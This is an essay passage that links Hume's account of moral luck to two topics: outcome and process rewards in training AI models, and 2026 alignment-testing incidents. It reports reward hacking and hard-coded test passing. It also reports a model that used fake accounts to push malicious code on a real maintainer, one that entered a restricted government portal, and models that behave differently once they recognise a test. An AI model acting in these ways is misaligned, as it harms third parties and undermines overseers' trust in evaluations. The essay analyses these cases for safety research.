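Experiments that let people compare lucky and unlucky cases support Hume's claim that success earns warmer feelings but no extra merit. When Kneer and Machery's participants saw both cases, more than 80% refused to call the unlucky mother or toymaker more blameworthy than the lucky one. Experiments that show people a single case fit better with Smith's view that even the best minds keep some preference for success. The 44 people who judged by results despite rejecting the practice are a good example of what Smith called an irregularity.

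The experiments count against Hume's claim that correcting for fortune is easy. It seems easy once someone has presented two cases that differ only in outcome, but people rarely make this comparison themselves. A jury, for example, hears about one driver and one death. To correct for fortune, jurors would have to imagine the same drive on an empty road and ask whether they would think better of the driver. Kneer and Skoczeń found that imagining another ending only partly reduces the effect of the outcome, which suggests that the correction takes more than imagination.

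Hume could reply that he was describing general judgments about degrees of virtue, not what people say just after reading about a drowned child. That is fair, but it makes his claim harder to test, because his defenders can always say that people who are swayed by results have not yet reached their general judgment. Comparing cases side by side is a reasonable way to test it. If most people had still called Anna the worse mother after reading about Beth, it would have been hard to argue that their considered judgment ignores fortune.

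All these experiments change the result of something a person did, so they concern the thief on the road and the snails in the orchard. They provide little evidence about the prisoner in the dungeon, who never had a chance to act. Most of them also test judgments of blame, whereas Hume's example is about praise. People might readily excuse a careless mother from extra blame and yet hesitate to give a prisoner full credit for meals she never served. The obvious experiment would be to describe the generous woman in the town to one group, the equally generous prisoner to another and both women to a third, and ask how good a person each is.

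### Machines in the person's place

Hidalgo and colleagues, in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), gave some people a story about a person and others the same story with a machine in the person's place. They found that people judge humans more by their intentions and machines more by their results.

This could be a reasonable response to having less information. Most people know roughly what goes on in a driver's mind, but much less about what goes on in a machine that drives, so they have to judge by the accident, like the insurer who has not seen the film. But they may also think that a machine has no intentions to judge, in which case they would still judge by the accident even if they knew more about how it works. One way to test the two explanations would be to have an engineer show people that a machine had chosen well and been unlucky. If they were only short of information, they should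 then forgive it as readily as they forgive Beth.

Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), asked what makes people willing to blame a machine. In their story, an AI system risks poisoning people by using a new fertilizer. The more participants thought the system knew of the risk, the more they blamed it, and they were more willing to think it knew when its abilities in the story were more sophisticated. The participants seem to have blamed only things they thought had minds, as Hume thought people do, but some were willing to see the machine as having something like a mind.

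## Rewarding steps or results when training AI models, 2022 to 2026

People who train AI models also have to choose whether to reward a model for reaching the right answer or for reasoning well on the way to it.

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, writes text one small piece at a time, using billions of adjustable numbers to determine how likely each possible next piece is. In reinforcement learning, a training program has the model attempt a task many times, gives each attempt a score called a reward, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually have a model write out its reasoning before it answers a mathematics or programming problem, so the program can score the reasoning as well as the answer.

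An outcome reward depends only on the final result. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 if not. A process reward depends on the quality of the steps, and the textbook defines it as the sum of the steps' scores. Suppose a model has to solve 3*x* − 7 = 11 and writes 3*x* = 18, then *x* = 5. Its outcome reward is 0, but a process reward could give it a point for the correct first step. Outcome rewards are easy to assign wherever a computer can check the answer, but they don't show which step went wrong. Process rewards do, though someone or something has to judge every step.

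### Lucky answers

Suppose a model reasons soundly in 60% of its attempts and gets the right answer in 95% of those. In the other 40% it reasons badly, and still gets the right answer a quarter of the time. Out of 100 attempts, this gives:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 57 | 3 |
| Bad reasoning | 10 | 30 |

Ten of the 67 right answers (about 15%) rest on bad reasoning, but an outcome reward gives them full marks. Three of the 33 wrong answers (about 9%) get no marks even though they followed sound reasoning, perhaps with a slip in copying out the result.

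Luck matters more when the answer is easy to guess. If there were only two possible answers, bad reasoning might be right half the time, and 26% of the right answers would come from it. If bad reasoning were right only 1% of the time, the share would be under 1%. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) similarly reports that models solving mathematics problems very rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, while models choosing the better of two responses often chose correctly but gave a flawed explanation.

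Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 237 solutions by three leading models to 79 very hard physics questions. Of the 154 right answers, 24 (16%) came with at least one false step, almost the same share as in the made-up example. These answers were not necessarily all lucky, because the researchers counted any false claim, even one the model made while exploring an approach it later dropped. A solution with a false step could therefore still contain a sound argument for its answer. All 83 solutions with wrong answers contained a mistake in the reasoning, so no sound solution went without credit. But the researchers had corrected the official answers to 14 of the 79 questions. A training program that used the uncorrected answers could have penalized a model that was right but unlucky.

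### Step-by-step feedback in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school word problems. They trained one version of their model on outcomes by having it write 96 solutions to each problem, keeping those with the right final answer, training it on those and repeating the cycle. They trained another version to imitate complete solutions written by people, which counts as process feedback because it covers every step. Human raters then looked for mistakes in solutions that reached the right answer.

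The researchers also trained separate models, called reward models, to score solutions, and used them to choose among 96 attempts at each test problem. They trained one kind on whether final answers were right and another on people's judgments of the steps.

| How they trained the model | How they chose among its attempts | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| On right final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
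| On human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On right final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| On human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| On human solutions | Process-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two versions gave wrong answers about equally often, but the one trained on outcomes made reasoning mistakes in far more of its right answers. The size of this gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if one was enough. In one problem, the model had to work out how many masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the right answer, 12.

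Scores from the reward models trained only on final answers agreed with people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the correctness of the final answer, which the models had been trained to predict, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they trained a model to get high scores from such a reward model, instead of training it directly on right answers, the share of right answers reached with a bad step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. Outcome labels can therefore produce something like process feedback, at least in mathematics, where a bad step usually makes the answer wrong. They expected outcome and process feedback to differ more in other fields where, for example, manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report.

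*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. People working for OpenAI marked individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the product of these probabilities was the solution's score. A solution with ten steps rated 98% each scores 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, but a single step rated 30% instead lowers the score to 0.25.

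For each of 500 test problems, this reward model chose among many solutions, and its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The researchers did not use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results measure only how well it judges finished solutions.

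The two reward models had also learned from different solutions. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues used their best reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on identical solutions. The smaller models did best when trained on labels for each step, next best with the large model's labels for whole solutions, and worst with labels based only on checking the final answer. Unlike the answer check, the large model could mark down a right answer that rested on bad reasoning. This is good evidence that rewarding lucky answers does some harm, even if we care only about getting more right answers.

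### The turn to checkable answers

Two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek got excellent results without judging steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which was rewarded only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. A program checked its mathematics answers against known solutions and ran its code on test cases. During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer, and it began to re-examine earlier steps, although nobody had given it examples of this.

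The training program compared 16 attempts at the same question with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58, so training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Every step of a right attempt gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any bad steps in it.

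DeepSeek had tried process reward models and gave three reasons for setting them aside:

1. It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Models did not label steps well enough, and people cannot label enough of them.
3. A model in training finds ways to get high scores from a reward model without reasoning better, which researchers call reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates the process.

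DeepSeek still thought process reward models were good at choosing among finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues had used theirs to do. Its third reason, reward hacking, also applies to reward models that judge only results. When DeepSeek trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it used a reward model for general helpfulness only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. It also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese, even though this made R1 slightly less accurate.

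By the end of 2025 DeepSeek had returned to judging reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wrote that a model can reach a correct answer through "flawed logic or fortunate errors", and that many proofs have no final answer to check. They trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and grade it 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded it for matching human experts' grades. A verifier could still earn this reward by luck, giving a flawed proof the right grade while inventing faults that were not there, so they trained another model to check whether the faults were real. By that model's ratings, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades stayed as accurate. The model they trained with the verifier's help solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an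 undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

### Cheating the check and pleasing the judge

Training on automatically checkable answers had become standard by 2026. The case for it is strong, because a computer can check millions of answers and will mark a wrong sum wrong however well the answer is written. But an outcome reward goes to anything that passes the check. If a programming task comes with ten test cases, a program that recognizes those ten inputs and returns the expected outputs gets full marks without solving the problem.

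Uesato and colleagues gave the more worrying example of an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction. It could earn a high reward by steering people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people rated each of its actions separately, a later change in their preferences would not raise the reward for the action that caused it. Training would then give the assistant no reason to manipulate them, though it would not directly prevent manipulation.

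Outcome rewards can also produce written reasoning that has little effect on the model's answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle and tested its reasoning in two ways. They cut the reasoning short at various points and made the model answer at once. If its original answer was still just as likely, the missing part had made no difference. They also tested whether another model could find the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. After training on outcomes, the reasoning mattered less to the answer in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the other model was less able to find the answer from it in 17.

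Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy had risen by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well, so it had probably never needed the reasoning. Adding a reward for the two measures improved them without reducing accuracy. The models were small, so the results may not hold for the largest ones. But *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) also found that when a model could rarely solve a problem at the start, its right answers tended to come with worse reasoning, and on some problems this reasoning stayed poor throughout training.

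Process rewards can fail because a judge may reward steps that only look good. A process reward model learns from imperfect labels, and according to *VeriGate* (2026), a model trained on its scores can exploit its systematic errors. The reward model may, for instance, give high scores to fluent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Hume's "seeming tendencies" have the same problem, since a cold man would win approval for his warm manner. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that step-by-step rewards can also produce needlessly long reasoning, as one might expect if every acceptable step is rewarded.

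Several proposals from 2026 combine rewards for steps with rewards for results. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares step scores only among attempts with the same outcome. Suppose two wrong solutions get 0.9 and 0.5 for their steps. Their average is 0.7, so the first gains 0.2 and the second loses 0.2, and wrong solutions as a group gain nothing by being fluent. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with programmed checks on each step. Fluent writing is much less likely to earn undeserved reward from these checks, but they cover only what a program can check. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a verifier only for predicting whether the outcome is right, and uses this to improve its judgments of individual steps. This deliberately uses an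 effect like the one Uesato and colleagues found by accident in 2022.

On this evidence, developers have good reason to rely mainly on outcome rewards where the check is hard to game. They need some way to judge the reasoning where there is no answer to check, as with proofs, or where people will rely on the reasoning itself.

### Training rewards and Hume's fortune

Nobody seems to have compared these rewards with Hume's argument about unlucky virtue, so the comparison is only an analogy. Two writers have come close to making it. In *Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents*, Murray (2017) argued that we should judge an AI system by its internal states and not call its behaviour wrong because of factors outside its control. In a footnote, Murray credits Eric O. Scott with the reply that someone who judges by consequences can avoid the problem of moral luck by considering many trials.

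Tomasik (2013), in *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?*, gave an example of this reply. Mariko uses a quick method to kill the fish her family catches, to spare them from suffocating. It works 99% of the time, which has a value of 1, and fails 1% of the time, which has a value of −1. If she learns purely from results, her estimate of the method's value will settle near 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Suffocation has a value of 0, so she will keep using the method despite the failures. Tomasik recommended judging by results for small actions that people repeat often, and judging the decision itself when there are only a few trials. He thought the leaders who risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 deserved blame even though no war followed.

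The same argument applies to lucky answers, which are right despite bad reasoning. With 67 right answers out of 100, DeepSeek's formula gives each right attempt an advantage of 0.70 and each wrong one −1.42. Sound attempts are right 95% of the time, so they average 0.95 × 0.70 − 0.05 × 1.42 ≈ 0.60. Bad ones are right 25% of the time and average 0.25 × 0.70 − 0.75 × 1.42 ≈ −0.89. Training therefore makes bad reasoning less likely overall, even though it rewards the ten lucky attempts. R1-Zero's training used 512 attempts in each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in all, enough for good and bad luck to largely cancel out.

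An outcome reward averaged over many varied tasks measures something close to what Hume called a tendency, while the result of a single episode may depend on luck. A follower of Hume could accept outcome rewards as evidence of which kinds of reasoning usually succeed, while denying that one lucky answer was good reasoning. The analogy is imperfect because a reward also changes the model, whereas blaming a driver does not change how she drove. If a kind of task comes up only once or twice in training, rewarding a lucky answer may reinforce a bad habit that later training does not correct.

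More trials do not help against cheating. The program that recognizes its ten test inputs passes every time, so repetition only strengthens the model's habit of writing such programs. The program passes because it has a real tendency to pass the tests, not because of luck, but it has no tendency to do the job it was written for, and the reward measures only the first tendency. As with Fabius's caution, the judgment depends on the reference circumstances, which here are the training tasks and their checks. Varied tasks help if a trick that works on one fails on another, but not if every check has the same weakness.

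Process rewards don't measure character directly either. They score what a model writes in a single attempt, and Hume thought words were a poorer sign of character than actions. The experiments by Yu and colleagues also suggest that a model's written reasoning may have little influence on its answer.

Process rewards do help in cases like that of Hume's prisoner. If a question is so hard that all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, the standard deviation is zero, and the formula gives 0/0, as Hutcheson's did for someone with no ability to do good. Programmers usually add a tiny number to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. An attempt that was sound until its last line then has no more effect on the model than one that was nonsense from the start, whereas a process reward could be higher for the first.

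## Judging an AI model's dispositions from tests and incidents, 2025 to 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguishes two kinds of test that can help developers decide whether to release a trained model. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a protected computer. Alignment tests measure whether it will misbehave when it has an opportunity, which the institute considers a much harder scientific problem.

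An alignment test therefore tests a disposition. Testers can't wait for a real opportunity or permit real damage, so they invent a situation in which the model could finish its task by wronging somebody. Nobody gets hurt whatever the model does. A jailer could test Hume's prisoner in much the same way, by sending an actor to her cell to beg for half her bread.

Testers count a model's bad conduct against it even when the situation is staged, because a model that attacks an imaginary stranger may well attack a real one. Someone who judged purely by results would have nothing to count against the model, since a staged attack harms no one.

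### The test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 UK AISI tested whether AI models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran the challenge 122 times with several models, left them connected to the internet and switched off some safety filters. In 10 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, out of the 43 runs that Mythos 5 made, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

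In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a mistake in the instructions had put the intended solution off limits, so the task was very hard or impossible within the rules. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

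Both organisations still judged the conduct severely. Anthropic called it "a serious failure of alignment" and, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), "a severe form of dishonesty". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes it as "still a serious incident" despite the lack of harm. Both organisations judged Mythos 5 roughly as Smith judged the man who fires a pistol at his enemy and misses.

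Mythos 5 was also unlucky in its circumstances. Few models face a nearly impossible task with a live internet connection and no filters, and the institute acknowledged that its own design choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour. Nagel's concentration camp officer could also blame his circumstances. A follower of Hume would answer that the circumstances only revealed the fault. But Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 of its 43 runs, so someone who watched only one run would probably have seen nothing wrong. The disposition is better described as a rate, about 21% in this situation, than as something a model either has or lacks.

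It also matters what Mythos 5 thought it was doing. It called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If that was a reasonable mistake, the case is closer to Cushman's story of Jenny, who burns her partner with a weld she thinks is harmless. In August the researchers did not yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

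### Running the same moment again

The institute's researchers returned to the question in October, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They restarted the worst run from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, it works on a long task from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Then they either let the model continue on a simulated internet or asked it directly about the attack.

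After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification and counted how often each appeared when they asked the model whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 17% it argued that a proper exercise would never send anyone to attack an outsider, so the maintainer could not be an outsider. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was fake.

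A merely careless reasoner would sometimes make the opposite mistake and take a simulated person for a real one, but the researchers found no clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 also made more of these mistakes than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 was probably using "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion depends partly on what would allow the task to continue. They suspect that training reinforced this reasoning because it helps models finish tasks. That would be a drawback of rewarding results, but the researchers had no access to the details of the training and their evidence is indirect.

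The severe verdict is based on how Mythos 5 formed its convenient belief and on its persistence when the evidence changed. Both would have been just as bad if the maintainer had accepted the code and thousands of people had installed it.

The institute could put Mythos 5 back at nearly the same moment 225 times, 25 for each of nine amounts of added information. No spectator can do this with a person, such as by returning the emigrant to Germany in 1930 to see whether he becomes a camp officer. Repeating the test also answers Hume's complaint that a single action is over too soon to tell us much about anyone, though the researchers were relying on an imitation of the original situation.

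### The Medicare portal

In the other incident, in June, a model belonging to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, entered a restricted Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) explains that this happened during internal training and evaluation, and apologises for both the access and the company's response. OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, nearly three months after the breach. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) adds that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient or client records.

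The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted that the direct implications were minor. He still called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and warned that there might be more serious implications in other areas. In calling it unacceptable, he judged the conduct by its tendency. Entering systems without permission usually does more damage than it did this time, so the small result is a poor guide to how bad the conduct was.

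People could reach this verdict without judging the model's motives, just as they can object to a burglar's break-in before they know what he was thinking, even if the safe was empty. Much of the anger was also about OpenAI's delay, a human failing that had nothing to do with luck. The case is therefore weaker evidence than the July test of what the model was disposed to do, but it is good evidence that people will condemn conduct that did little harm.

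It is harder to tell whether Albanese would have reacted as strongly if the model had tried to enter the portal and failed. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) links the government's plan for a new regulator to the breach. The psychologists' experiments suggest that a failed attempt would have provoked a milder response, even from people who thought it as wrong as a successful one.

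### A hundred staged scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 automatically generated, staged scenarios to find out whether the attack in July was a freak event. Each scenario gave the model a cybersecurity challenge with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how far the model went towards attacking someone outside the challenge, from looking into a third party to trying to deliver malicious code. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it did not.

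| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
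| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

OpenAI makes the GPT models, and Anthropic makes the rest. The two models at the bottom have the same score but probably different dispositions. Opus 5.5 mostly held back on the ground that an attack would be wrong or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected obstacles, and it sometimes developed and tested attacks that it never delivered. GPT-5.5 resembles Thomson's corrupt judge who is never offered a bribe. Opus 4.8 may also look better than it is, because it ran out of room for text before the test finished in 153 of its 200 runs.

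The restarted July run supports this reading of GPT-5.5. Mythos 5 had already overcome the practical obstacles, and GPT-5.5 often continued the attack when it took over from that point. So did Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, which had almost never carried an attack through in the staged scenarios. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Opus 5.5 never continued it.

Mythos 5.1 therefore looks nearly faultless in situations where a model would have to begin an attack, and much worse in situations where one is already under way. People may be similar, since someone who would never start a fraud might go along with one that a predecessor had started. Which result matters more depends on the intended use, as the choice between Fabius and Scipio did. A company that plans to hand half-finished work from one model to another has particular reason to look at how the model behaves when an attack is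 already under way.

### What a clean record rules out

A score of zero does not mean that a model never misbehaves. Suppose it misbehaves at random in a proportion *p* of situations like those in the test. The chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without misbehaving is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out values of *p* that would make a clean record less than 5% likely, so the highest rate left standing satisfies

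(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the rate could still be about 0.3%. If people then used the model a million times in situations like those in the tests, it could misbehave 3,000 times. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million uses, testers would need about three million clean tests.

By the same rule, Opus 5.5's 300 clean runs are consistent with a rate of up to 1%, and GPT-5.5's 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%. These limits are too low if the runs were not independent. Opus 5.5 went through each of the 100 scenarios three times. If it always did the same thing in the same scenario, the repeats would add no information, and its limit would be about 3%.

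The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Most people ask a model for something like a recipe or a spreadsheet formula rather than set it an almost impossible hacking challenge. Temptation is more common in test scenarios than in ordinary use, so a rate measured in tests should not be multiplied by the number of ordinary uses.

Anthropic's search of its own records shows how much this choice matters. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 481 million transcripts of Anthropic's models at work found four severe incidents, or one per 120 million transcripts. All four occurred in cybersecurity tests that had been connected to the internet by mistake. An earlier scan covered only the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed a model could have got online during such a test, and it found three of the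 four incidents, or one per 47,000. This rate is about 2,500 times higher because the smaller set leaves out most of the transcripts in which the models had no such opportunity. It is still far below the nine in 43 that Mythos 5 produced for the institute, on a harder task.

The lowest figure is accurate for the 481 million transcripts, but a developer who quoted it as a description of the models' dispositions would mislead readers. For the same reason, the emigrant's quiet life in Argentina is little evidence of how he would have run a camp.

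### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does outside. Models increasingly recognize tests, which can distort the results. A model may behave better than usual if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, or worse if it only thinks its surroundings are fake, because it then expects no real consequences.

It is hard to say whether Anthropic's newer models have improved, because they attacked far less often than Mythos 5 but also wrote far more often that the task might be a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues say they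 cannot confidently attribute the drop to training.

Suppose a model passes all 1,000 tests but recognises 900 of them as tests, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 100 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects nothing therefore rises from 0.3% to about 3%, or about 30,000 failures in a million uses.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal workings as well as its words. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or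 by how much.

If we discarded 43% of 1,000 clean tests, the limit would rise only from 0.3% to about 0.5%. But the tests a model recognises are unlikely to be a random selection, because a chance to do something dreadful and get away with it makes a situation look staged. The remaining tests may then be the least tempting ones, from which we learn least about what the model would do under temptation.

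GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate of attack may overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89% of its runs in the 100 scenarios it wrote, correctly, that the responses it was getting were fabricated. The institute still recommends counting such attacks as important evidence. A model that attacks because it believes its targets aren't real is dangerous if it is often wrong about that. Mythos 5 had called its surroundings fake just as readily when they were real, and OpenAI found similar remarks in 0.76% of its models' ordinary internal work.

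### Whether a model has a character

Hume expected a virtue to show in a person's conduct generally, but the results for Mythos 5 make it doubtful that a model's dispositions are so consistent. The model answered as a decent person would when researchers asked it about the attack, yet it carried out the attack during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks.

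Five of the other six models showed the same gap, though the result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Earlier research on models' stated values is also mixed. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that the choices formed fairly consistent rankings, more so in larger models. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), found that models' answers to questions about cultural values changed a good deal with the format of the question. Both studies used models that are now old and relied largely on the models' stated preferences. The July test suggests that even perfectly consistent answers would not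 be enough to predict how a model acts in the middle of a task.

Inconsistent behavior doesn't rule out talk of character, because people are inconsistent too. A shopkeeper may be honest with his customers but cheat on his taxes, or be patient with them but shout at his children. We describe such people by naming the circumstances in which they show each trait. Mythos 5 could similarly be called scrupulous in conversation and unscrupulous when a task is going badly. This would be a real disposition in the sense that it allows predictions, but it is much less useful than a general trait, because a buyer relying on it has to know every circumstance that changes the model's behavior.

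Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour separately from misalignment that depends on context. It considers a severe and unknown case of the first kind very unlikely, but lists among its limitations that some forms of the second kind may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

A model's character is also less lasting than a person's in one respect, because a developer can change how the model behaves from one version to the next. Mythos 5 completed its attack in 60% of the staged scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, though awareness of the test may account for much of that difference. All copies of a single version share the same training, so a judgment of Mythos 5 applies to every copy of it, but its successor has to be judged separately.

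### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's document, called Claude's constitution, relies more on good values and judgment than on detailed rules. Its few absolute prohibitions limit Claude's own actions and do not require it to prevent certain results by any means necessary. Claude complies if it refuses to help build a biological weapon, even if somebody else then builds one.

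Under the constitution, Claude should also behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and should "behave as if the consequences may be real", in a passage that cheema quotes. By this standard, Mythos 5 would have been at fault in the July test even if the maintainer had been imaginary, because it could not have known that for certain and would have been right only by luck.

OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Its 2025 versions distinguish the risk that a model pursues the wrong goal from the risk that it understands the task but makes a mistake in carrying it out. A model that deletes a user's files because it misread the request has pursued the wrong goal, while one that slips and gives the wrong dose of a medicine has made a mistake in carrying out the task. Hume might have called both failures defects of mind,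 since he counted good sense among the virtues, but Kant would have treated them very differently.

Both documents instruct models to take likely harm seriously, so results matter in both. A model can weigh how probable and how severe a harm is before it acts, but the actual outcome is known only afterwards. Developers therefore have a practical reason to write instructions about judgment and expected effects, even if they care only about outcomes.

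### Whether anyone can blame a machine

Anthropic's phrase "a severe form of dishonesty" sounds like moral blame. Hume limited virtue and vice to thinking beings, so he would first have asked whether Mythos 5 thinks.

Several philosophers deny that machines can deserve blame. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that holding a machine responsible makes sense only if we can punish it, and that we can't punish something that can't suffer. Carissa Véliz argued in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that algorithms are not moral agents because they feel nothing, and so cannot understand what it means to hurt somebody. If either is right, machines have no moral luck, because luck cannot change how much blame something deserves if it can never deserve any.

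Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders held in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that an artificial agent can be the source of good or evil even if it has no mental states, and that people can respond by modifying or disconnecting it. They called this accountability and distinguished it from responsibility, which would justify praise and blame.

The institute's verdict on Mythos 5 does not depend on who is right. A misaligned model is one that tends to act against the limits people have given it, and the restarted runs support that description whether or not the model has feelings. "Dishonesty" is harder to interpret. It could mean that the model has a stable tendency to mislead people, which the fake accounts support, or that it deserves reproach, which would take a theory of its mind to establish. A developer deciding whether to release the model only needs to know whether it has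 the tendency to mislead.

### Paying for harm

Courts can also decide compensation claims without answering these questions. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must show that a product was defective, that they suffered damage of a kind the directive covers, such as an injury, and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless or that the software had a bad character.

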